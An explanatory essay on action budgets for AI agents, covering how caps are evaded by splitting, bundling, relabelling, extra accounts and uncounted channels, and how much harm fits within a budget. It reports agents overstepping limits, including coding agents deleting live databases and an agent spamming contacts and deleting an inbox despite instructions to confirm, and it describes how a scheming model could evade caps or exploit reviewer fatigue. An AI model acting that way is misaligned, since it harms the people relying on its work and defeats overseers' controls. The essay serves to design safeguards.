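Agents can evade a rule that applies only above a certain size by splitting an action into smaller ones. If an accounts department's agents need a person's approval for payments over $5,000, they can pay a $20,000 invoice in four equal parts without approval. A limit on the number of payments does not have this problem, because four payments use four units of the budget instead of one.

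Splitting is an old problem in US law. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The rule doesn't limit how much customers may deposit, but it gives anyone who wants to avoid the report a reason to make several smaller deposits.

Banks therefore have to add up transactions. eCFR's *Aggregation*, a section of the federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of a bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch on Saturday and $6,000 at another on Monday, a bank that knows about both has to report $12,000.

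Deposits of $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday escape this rule, but a separate criminal law covers them. That law, published by govinfo as *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans structuring transactions with one or more institutions to evade a report, or helping someone else to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or takes part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

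Adding up transactions works only if whoever does it can see all of them. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, considered a customer who sent cash through two agents of the same money-transfer company in one day. Only the company could add up the two transactions, because neither agent knew about the other's. If the customer had used two unrelated companies, neither could have done so. Another FinCEN ruling concerned a bank that had to decide whether to add together cash deposits made to three accounts, including one for the customer's wholesale food business. Similarly, a budget on AI agents has to count actions across all the agents, and someone has to work out which accounts share an owner.

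A longer period catches slower splitting but also combines unrelated acts. If the $10,000 threshold applied to weekly totals, banks would have to report every market trader who deposits $2,500 each weekday.

The structuring offence has no fixed period, but it depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it each evening breaks no law, while someone who splits $18,000 into two $9,000 deposits to avoid a report commits a crime. The bank's records look identical, so prosecutors need other evidence of intent, and an AI agent's intent would be even harder to prove.

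There is little evidence on how well the law against structuring works. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from TRAC, a research centre that tracks federal prosecutions, lists four convictions for part of fiscal year 2026. The low number could mean that the law deters people, that investigators miss most offenders, or that prosecutors prefer other charges.

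### Bundling

A plain count has the opposite weakness, because it rewards packing more into each unit. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such a count to test how well models ration a shared budget. It gives a model six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one allowance of actions for all six. Any command that performs computation counts as one action, however many operations it contains, so a script that checks a million cases counts the same as a script that checks one. Separate commands count as one action each, even if the model sends them in a single message.

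The number of actions a model takes can be a loose measure of the work it does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 4.85 out of six mathematics problems when allowed six actions in total, and 4.46 when allowed only one. In programming, where the model has to compile and test its answers, cutting the limit from 16 actions to 4 lowered the score from 4.52 to 2.24. Bundling work into fewer actions may not be the main reason the mathematics score fell so little, because models could reason in text without using actions, and the software blocked commands that touched more than one problem's files.

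A robot experiment in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) shows bundling more directly. One agent, which controlled the robot through simple tool calls, pulled a door's handle a few centimetres per call and was still pulling when its 40 calls ran out. Another agent, which could write code, worked out where the hinge was and pulled the handle along the whole arc in one call.

An operator can partly prevent bundling by counting each call in a batch. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, an agent may send several calls together, but each attempted call uses one unit of the budget. Running a script also uses one unit, whatever the script does, so this rule works only for calls that the counter can read.

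Counting effects at the system that receives them, such as a mail server, also captures those produced by scripts. But a single payment can be very large and a single release can contain many changes, so the operator also needs to limit size. Some legitimate work will need an exception to that limit.

### Relabelling

When some kinds of action count less against a budget than others, there is an incentive to label actions as those kinds. In the 2026 wiki incident, OpenAI's controls treated requests as reading when they changed pages. Any category that doesn't count against the budget, such as draft pull requests on GitHub or automatic replies in Microsoft's email service, creates the same incentive.

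Exempting some categories of action from the budget can still be sensible. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, allows 150 actions per run but does not count use of the agent's memory, which affects nobody else. The exemption would become a loophole if agents could later share their memories with outsiders, so operators need to review exemptions whenever the tools change.

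Wang and colleagues have a useful rule for commands that mix counted and uncounted operations. A command that copies a file, which doesn't count, and compiles a program, which does, counts as one action. An operator could extend this rule by counting every unclear action at the highest rate, but honest agents also send unclear commands. If the highest rate were 50 units and the budget 1,000, twenty harmless commands that the software failed to recognise would use up the budget.

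Auditing a sample of labels takes less work than checking every one. If an operator checks a random 1% of labels against what the actions did, an agent that mislabels 300 actions has about a 95% chance of being caught at least once. Most of the 300 will already have taken effect by then, so audits suit reversible actions.

### Multiplying identities

Under Microsoft's formula for outside email, 500 × L^0.7 + 9,500, where L is the number of licences, one organisation with 100 licences may reach 22,059 recipients a day. If its owner instead set up 100 organisations with one licence each, they could reach 10,000 apiece, or 1,000,000 in total, about 45 times as many.

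Most of the gain comes from the fixed 9,500 recipients that every organisation gets, which add up to 950,000 of the million for a hundred organisations. The rest comes from the exponent, since 100 licences add 12,559 recipients in one organisation but 50,000 when each is in a separate organisation.

Any allowance that falls per head rewards splitting in this way. Let f(n) be the allowance for an organisation with n licences, and suppose that f(n)/n gets smaller as n grows. If the owner divides n licences into groups of a and b, each group has a higher allowance per licence than the whole had, so

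f(a) + f(b) > a × f(n)/n + b × f(n)/n = f(n)

A strictly proportional allowance would remove the gain. At 221 recipients per licence, 100 licences would allow about 22,100 recipients a day however the owner arranged them. But a self-employed person could then email only 221 outsiders a day, while a company with 100,000 licences could email about 22 million, roughly 14 times its present cap. The rule also works only if licences cost money, because anyone can sign up for more free ones.

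Microsoft's lower caps for new organisations reduce but do not remove the gain from splitting licences across many organisations. At 10% of the normal cap, 100 new one-licence organisations could reach 100,000 outsiders a day in their first month, 4.5 times as many as one established organisation with 100 licences could. In the second month, at 25%, they could reach 250,000. These are upper limits, because Microsoft may also restrict senders for suspicious behaviour, spam or fraudulent payments.

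To close the gap completely, Microsoft would have to know that all 100 organisations had the same owner. Ordinary identity checks confirm that a person or company exists, but not that it has no other account. To confirm that too, all account providers would have to use one issuer of identities or compare their records. The check would also have to identify the people who own each company, since one person can register many companies. Stolen and rented identities would still pass the check unless the provider later rechecked who was using the account.

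#### Thousands of accounts at Anthropic

A determined organisation can obtain thousands of identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies. The companies trained their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. One reseller of access ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

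By September the campaigns had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four companies in enough detail to estimate how much each account did.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 770,000 in ten days | About 280 |
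| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Nearly 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

A limit on each account could have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have affected Moonshot unless it was set too low to meet the needs of almost any paying customer.

These exchanges were requests to a model, not external actions. The companies may not have been trying to avoid account limits, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and they needed false accounts to use it at all. The attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. But the reports are good evidence that an organisation with money can get thousands of accounts when it has a reason to.

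Anthropic responds by tracing suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. In February it described accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who do not.

Tracing takes time, however, and the organisation may have more accounts ready. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would be unclear whose budget those requests should count against. Others used stolen access keys, so their requests would use up an innocent customer's budget. An operator that groups accounts because they look alike will sometimes make unrelated customers share one budget.

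### Passing the act to someone else

A budget on agents may stop counting an action once a person performs the last step. The September report describes a Chinese app studio whose dating apps presented AI personas as real people. Over two weeks in April, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the apps. The studio also hired people, who sent messages by tapping one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company.

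A model wrote those replies, but a count of Claude's messages would omit them, as would a count of messages sent without human involvement. The studio hired the workers to make the service look genuine, for example on video calls, not to avoid a count. But an operator under a budget could use the same arrangement to make a model's messages look like a person's.

A budget can also count an action against the wrong model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. If an answer told the customer's software to send an email, a budget on Kimi would count an action that Claude had chosen. Anthropic could have counted the email request, but only under one of thousands of false accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

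The usual remedy is to count an action against the budget of whoever started the chain, regardless of who finishes it. The cash rule does this by covering transactions "on behalf of" a person, so if someone sends a friend to the bank and the bank knows about it, the transaction still counts as theirs. An operator can apply the same rule to its own agents if their instructions carry an identifier, but outside its own systems the operator depends on others to pass the identifier on.

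### Moving to an uncounted channel

Senders can also switch to a channel that the budget doesn't count. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's staff switch to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A strict cap on one mail service would probably push some senders to another service similarly.

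Lawmakers have tended to close such routes one at a time. Congress made it a crime to split cash transactions at banks in 1986. In 1988 it required banks to verify the identity of people who buy cheques or money orders with $3,000 or more in cash. In 1992 it extended the splitting offence to cash carried across the border, and in 2001 to cash paid to ordinary businesses. Operators can redirect automated traffic much faster than lawmakers can close routes. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

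An operator can avoid this problem on its own systems by blocking every outside channel that has no counter. A hospital's agents could then send email and book appointments through approved services but could not post to websites. But someone would have to approve each new service before the agents could use it, even when a patient needs it today. The rule also doesn't cover agents that run on someone else's systems.

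### Deliberate evasion and drift

Drift, as used here, means that a system ends up using an uncounted route without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service agent with a cap of ten tool calls per task and rewards it for each customer it contacts. In some training runs, the agent calls the email tool ten times and reaches ten customers. In others, it writes a script that reaches 200 with one call. Training strengthens whatever earned more reward, so the agent will come to use scripts more often. It need not represent the cap as something to get around, and its written reasoning may never mention the cap.

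Similar incentives affect people. If a company pays a contractor for each resolved complaint but caps tool calls, the contractor will choose the tools that do the most per call. Programmers also build workarounds as a normal part of engineering. For example, the test software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) switches to another access key after a refusal.

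Threats of punishment can deter a person who means to evade a cap, but they don't prevent drift. Nobody would be at fault for drift under a purpose test like the one in the cash law. If training continues, closing one uncounted route is not enough, because the agent may learn to use another. The developer would have to count effects during training, before the habit forms.

An operator can look for both by comparing effects with counted units. If a fleet's emails per counted command rise from 1 to 40 after a model update, the count has become a poor measure of how many emails the fleet sends, whatever the cause. Running the same agents without the cap would help find the cause. If they still write as many scripts, they probably do so because scripts are efficient, but if they write scripts only under the cap, they are responding to it.

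### How agents behave under limits

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether AI agents evade a cap on external actions when evading it would benefit them. Several experiments from those years put agents under other limits, and their main finding is that agents use a limited allowance badly.

In one of Wang and colleagues' programming tests, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six problems. It used all ten on one problem, failed to solve it and never tried the others. On its own, the same model had solved four of those others with two actions each. Ten people read 18,000 runs from the study and marked mistakes such as using too many actions on one problem or giving up too early. Their categories did not include attempts to get around the action count, so the study cannot show whether there were any.

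Agents also keep going when a task is hopeless. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents 80 steps and obstacles they could not remove. In 98.6% of these runs the agents found enough evidence that they were stuck, but in 33.5% they used all 80 steps anyway. Gemini Flash guessed at credentials in 16.4% of its runs, which is an attempt to get past a barrier but not a limit on the number of actions.

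*BAGEN* also found that agents recognize failure late. On tasks they went on to fail, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the resources they would eventually consume. The researchers recorded each run without a cap and afterwards asked the model how much more it would need. The study therefore measures whether agents can predict their resource use, not what they do when a limit stops them.

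Raising the limit does not necessarily help. In the browser study, a cap of 40 actions ended fewer than 1% of runs. The researchers repeated 36 failed runs in which Claude Opus had reached the cap, allowing 60 actions and more time, and 28 failed again.

The closest test of deliberate evasion gave agents a target to meet instead of a cap to stay under. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 routine office tasks, such as coding invoices. The goal was to complete every item, but one item was impossible to complete within the rules. The agents had a forbidden tool that would have completed it, but they never used it in 840 runs.

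This is encouraging, but the temptation was weak. In 483 runs a message told the agent that using the forbidden tool would count towards the target, but in all but 30 the agent had already set the impossible item aside. Zero uses in those 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The instructions also explicitly prohibited the tool, whereas a route the budget doesn't count usually looks like an ordinary way to do the job. Nobody had trained these agents under a cap that rewarded them for finding such a route.

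Researchers could test this directly by capping the number of emails agents can send and giving them a second way to send emails that doesn't count toward the cap. They could then compare how often agents use the second way with and without the cap, and repeat the comparison after training that rewards agents for reaching more customers.

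## How much harm fits inside the budget?

Agents that never game the count can still do serious harm within it, because a count limits the number of actions and not the effect of each one. If no single action can do more than H of harm, then N actions can do at most

N × H

A shop that lets its agents issue up to 200 refunds a day, of up to $40 each, can lose at most $8,000 a day to wrong refunds. The budget limits only the number of refunds, so a separate rule has to set the $40 limit. If the harm from each action has no limit, the total has no limit either, and even a budget of one action a day could allow a disaster.

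H must also account for what the agents have already done. Deleting either the original or its only backup does little harm while the other exists, but deleting both loses the data. The safe value of H is therefore the most harm one action could add, whatever the agents did before it.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Suppose a company's agents could take 100,000 different actions in a day, and ten of them would each cost the company $1 million. If the agents take all 100,000, the company loses $10 million. If a cap allows only 1,000, and the agents are no more likely to pick a harmful action than any other, each harmful action has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss falls to $100,000, and on about nine days in ten the company loses nothing.

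A system that picks its actions can still take all ten, using only 1% of the budget. The company then loses $10 million, as it would with no cap or even with a cap of ten actions.

The benefit of fewer random errors is also smaller than it looks, because the cap stops 99% of the useful work too. The expected harm per action does not change. The cap is worth having only if the company can do without most of the blocked actions.

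Many real errors are neither random nor malicious. An agent may favour a harmful action because it looks like a quick way past an obstacle. If the agents are a hundred times as likely to pick each harmful action as each harmless one, a cap of 1,000 will let through an average of about six of the ten harmful actions.

If nobody can check a model's aims, the company cannot tell whether to expect a loss of $100,000 or $10 million. The company can set the cap without trusting the model, but how much the cap protects it still depends on the model.

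A cap does help indirectly, by making review feasible. Reviewers who can examine 200 actions a day see 0.2% of 100,000 actions but 20% of 1,000. If they choose at random and recognise harm when they see it, their chance of finding at least one of the ten harmful actions rises from 2% to 89%. Finding one would give the company a reason to shut the model down, though most of the damage might already have happened.

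If serious harm takes many actions, a cap on the number of actions can prevent it whatever the model's aims. For example, if an unacceptable outcome takes at least 10,000 bad actions, a total cap of 1,000 rules it out. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation "low-stakes" if no small number of decisions matters much. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a draft argument that training AI systems through debate would make them safe, depends on the same condition. It concedes that the condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, though it might hold for early ones under careful enough controls.

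### Five hundred messages and one deletion

At the end of January 2026, software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, access to his iMessage account. It sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, conceded that the tool was "simply not done yet".

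A cap of 20 messages a day would have cut short the hundreds of messages to the same couple, but a cap on the number of different people contacted would have done little to limit them.

A budget that counts actions would not have helped PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that the company's customers relied on. This is probably the best-documented case of its kind, since both PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and its cloud host, Railway, published accounts. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

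Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account and used it to send one deletion request, which any budget above zero would have allowed. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds.

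The disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway had offsite copies and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

Railway could have enforced a budget of zero for such deletions by refusing the agent's request, but a counter attached to the agent's approved tools could have missed the request, because the agent sent it straight to Railway. Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. Computing quotes a rule that told the agent never to run destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked. The agent later described the deletion as a breach of that rule, although a model's account of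 why it did something is weak evidence.

Two months earlier, the owner of an online course platform had lost its database in a similar way. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the owner, writing as alexeyondata, describes asking Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. The owner had supplied an old copy of this file for comparison, but the agent replaced the current file with it. The old copy listed the live platform, so a single "destroy" command deleted the platform too, along with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's cloud business restored the data 24 hours later. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit had reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan (2025), *An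 AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

### Harm before anyone intervenes

A cap on the rate of actions has a second benefit, which is to give people time. The harm that agents can do before someone stops them is at most

rate × delay × harm per action

Suppose that an agent starts sending $40 refunds to the wrong customers.

| Refunds per hour | Time until someone stops the agent | Largest loss |
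|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (no cap) | 30 minutes | $100,000 |
| 60 | 30 minutes | $1,200 |
| 60 | A weekend (60 hours) | $144,000 |
| 60 | A year | $21 million |

The cap makes a large difference if somebody is watching the agent. But a capped agent that nobody checks over a weekend can lose more than an uncapped one that somebody stops within half an hour.

Christiano's post contains a more general version of this formula. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the number of decisions it makes in all. Christiano's goal is for the system to do worse than a well-aligned one by no more than an amount proportional to

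ρ × k × √T

Since k is the rate multiplied by the delay, ρ × k is the harm that can happen before a correction. The square root reflects repeated correction, and it means that four times as many decisions only double the bound. Christiano acknowledges that the standard proof does not cover neural networks. The argument also assumes that the developers can recognise a bad decision.

The delay includes both the time it takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to stop the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched OpenClaw delete her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). At Knight Capital, too, staff saw the problem long before they could stop it. An operator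 that relies on a rate cap therefore needs a stop button that works from anywhere, and should test it.

Agents can act so fast that even a short delay in stopping them can allow serious harm. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at an average of about 466 a second. A cap of one deletion a second would have limited the loss to about 103 files in the same time, but only if it counted files rather than commands.

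Adding a limit on the total gives some protection when nobody is watching. With a limit of 500 refunds a week as well as 60 an hour, the shop in the table can lose at most $20,000 in a week, unless a manager or script renews the allowance when it runs out.

Stopping the agent does not always stop the harm. If an agent has emailed 300 patients the wrong dose of a medicine, some will read the message hours after the operator blocks the agent. The harm per action in the formula has to include these later effects.

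### Weights by kind of action

The usual answer to the database problem is to make dangerous kinds of action use more of the budget. Suppose the ten actions in the earlier example that each do $1 million of damage are among 500 possible database deletions. If the daily budget is 1,000 units and each deletion uses 500, the agents can delete at most two databases a day. Even a system that picks the worst ones can then cause only $2 million of damage instead of $10 million. But the company also blocks nearly all of the 490 harmless deletions.

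In general, if an action of kind i can do at most Hᵢ of harm and costs wᵢ units, a budget of B units limits the total harm to

B × the largest value of Hᵢ / wᵢ

The guarantee therefore depends on the kind of action that can do the most harm per unit of budget. If an email uses one unit and can do at most $10 of harm, a budget of 1,000 units limits the harm from email to $10,000. If a deletion uses 500 units and can do $1 million of harm, that is $2,000 per unit, 200 times as much as email, and the limit for the whole budget rises to $2 million. To bring the limit back to $10,000, a deletion would have to use 100,000 units, which exceeds the budget and so amounts to a ban.

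Critics can object that weights bring back the judgement that counting was meant to avoid. Somebody has to decide, for example, that a deletion counts as much as 500 emails. The budget is then only as good as that decision, and people who find the budget inconvenient will press for lower weights.

But a plain count also has weights. It gives every action a weight of one, so deleting a company's database counts the same as sending a reminder about a dental appointment. Few people would choose those weights explicitly. Setting weights also requires a more modest kind of judgement than deciding to trust a model, because people can set them in advance, publish them and argue about them without knowing anything about the model's motives. The weights can be rough, since getting deletions wrong by a factor of two matters much less than counting them the same as emails. The right weights also allow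 more useful work, as the purchasing simulation showed.

The reply is partly convincing, but the kind of action is often a poor guide to its harm. Railway's software accepted the same type of request whether the volume held test data or a company's live records. The weight for "delete volume" must therefore be set for the worst case, or the software that deducts it from the budget must check what the volume holds.

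Someone other than the agent also has to decide what kind each action is. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a trusted register that identifies the kind by the tool that made the request, the address it went to and, afterwards, the receipt. An agent can then request a final transfer but cannot label it refundable. The register counts anything it does not recognise against the budget at the highest rate that might apply. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this makes the register and its auditors a new point of failure.

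#### Rare disasters

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each action the loss it will exceed only one time in twenty, which can leave out rare but large losses. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of costing $1 million and otherwise costs nothing. Its loss is zero more than 95% of the time, so the charge is zero, even though the average loss is $40,000. If agents take fifty such actions independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one causes the $1 million loss, and the total charge will still be zero.

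Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention an alternative called expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst cases. For the worst 5% of outcomes here, it would be $800,000. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to the steps of a single agent's task. Before each step, software estimates the risk of the worst outcomes and compares it with the remaining budget. If the step fits within the budget, the agent takes it, then stops if the step has used up the budget exactly. If the step would exceed the budget, the software has the agent propose something else and checks again.

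Charging for the worst cases suits database deletions better than charging for typical ones, but worst cases are harder to estimate because there are few disasters to learn from. If the estimates contain errors, asking an agent for another proposal also raises the chance that it ends up with a step whose risk the software has underestimated. Anthropic's permission system for Claude Code limits this by going back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

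### A small budget for irreversible actions

An operator could instead set two budgets, for example 1,000 ordinary actions a day and two irreversible ones. Agents then cannot make an extra deletion by sending fewer emails, and nobody has to decide how many emails a deletion is worth. Irreversible actions seem to be rare, at under 1% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample, so a separate limit need not delay much ordinary work.

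A limit on the number of irreversible actions still doesn't limit the harm each one can do. Two deletions a day could be two test volumes or two hospitals' records. Sahoo's scheme for military agents has the same problem, because it scores actions by how irreversible they are, up to a maximum of 1. A trivial permanent action and a permanent catastrophe would both score 1. The agent also pauses only once the running total has reached the limit, after the action that took it there has happened.

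Making actions reversible addresses the problem more directly, because it lowers H. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its programming interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it, as its dashboard for human users already did. If the same agent sent the same request now, PocketOS would lose only a few minutes. Someone still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. A missing production database is hard to overlook, but staff could easily miss the deletion of an archive they open once a year.

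The owner of the course platform made similar changes, adding backups that Terraform does not control, protection against deletion, and a nightly test that restores the database from its backup. Such tests are easy to neglect. In both incidents, the action that removed the data also appeared to remove the backups, so a backup that the agent can delete does not justify a lower estimate of H.

Many other actions cannot be undone, such as publishing a secret or sending a message that a customer has already read. An operator could hold such actions for a while before they take effect, as some mail programs do with sent mail. A ten-minute delay does almost no harm to a newsletter, but delaying a fraud warning that long may cost a customer money.

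### Human approval for the worst class

The remaining fix is to require a person's approval for the most dangerous actions and count the rest against the budget. Because people approve nearly everything, this gives less protection than it seems to against a model that chooses harmful actions, such as deleting a database.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

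If reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions, they would let through eight or nine of the ten $1 million actions. A system that chose when to act could get more through by waiting until the reviewer had approved 50 harmless requests.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the figure to about 90%. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result, and the testers were working in an artificial environment with no data of their own to lose. Still, the gap is large. The course platform's owner, who did have something to lose, saw the agent announce that it would run the destroy command, thought this sounded logical, and let it continue.

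Approval may still be useful for rare and important decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans probably get more attention because they come less often and explain what will happen. This favours limiting approval to the most harmful class of actions, so that a reviewer sees perhaps two requests a week rather than two hundred a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

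The request also has to describe the command's effect. The course platform's owner would have learned little from "Run terraform destroy?" but would probably have stopped the command if asked "Delete the live database, with 1.9 million answers from students?" Crane argued that a person should have to confirm such deletions by a method an agent cannot complete, such as a text message. The platform that carries out the deletion is the best place for this check, because the agent's own software may lack information about what the command will delete, or the agent may bypass that software.

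### Harms made of many small acts

Counting actions works best where each one does little harm and the total comes from repetition, as with spam. Mass persuasion may be a more serious example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists, among possible catastrophes, democratic institutions failing under sustained disinformation campaigns run with AI. This is a forecast, and the size of the effect is uncertain, but such a campaign would need a great many messages.

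Suppose someone wants to send five personal messages to each of two million voters, or 10 million in all, in the 30 days before an election. A shared cap of 10,000 messages a day would allow 300,000, which is 3% of the plan. If one message in 10,000 changed a vote, a figure invented for this example, the campaign would change 30 votes instead of 1,000.

Choosing targets well helps such a campaign less than it helps a system looking for databases to delete. The sender can write first to the people who are easiest to persuade, but each has only one vote. Targeting helps more if some messages matter far more than others. A false story sent to 300 journalists may reach more people than 300,000 private messages, and a single public post, which a cap on messages would count as one message, may reach millions.

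Small acts can also do harm that nobody recognises. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand the pieces. For example, agents might make 50 small changes a day to a company's accounting rules, each with a plausible reason, until no employee could explain how the accounts worked. A rate cap would slow this down, but the extra time would not help if people saw nothing wrong. A fixed total would at least stop the changes when it ran out, and someone would then have to decide whether to allow more.
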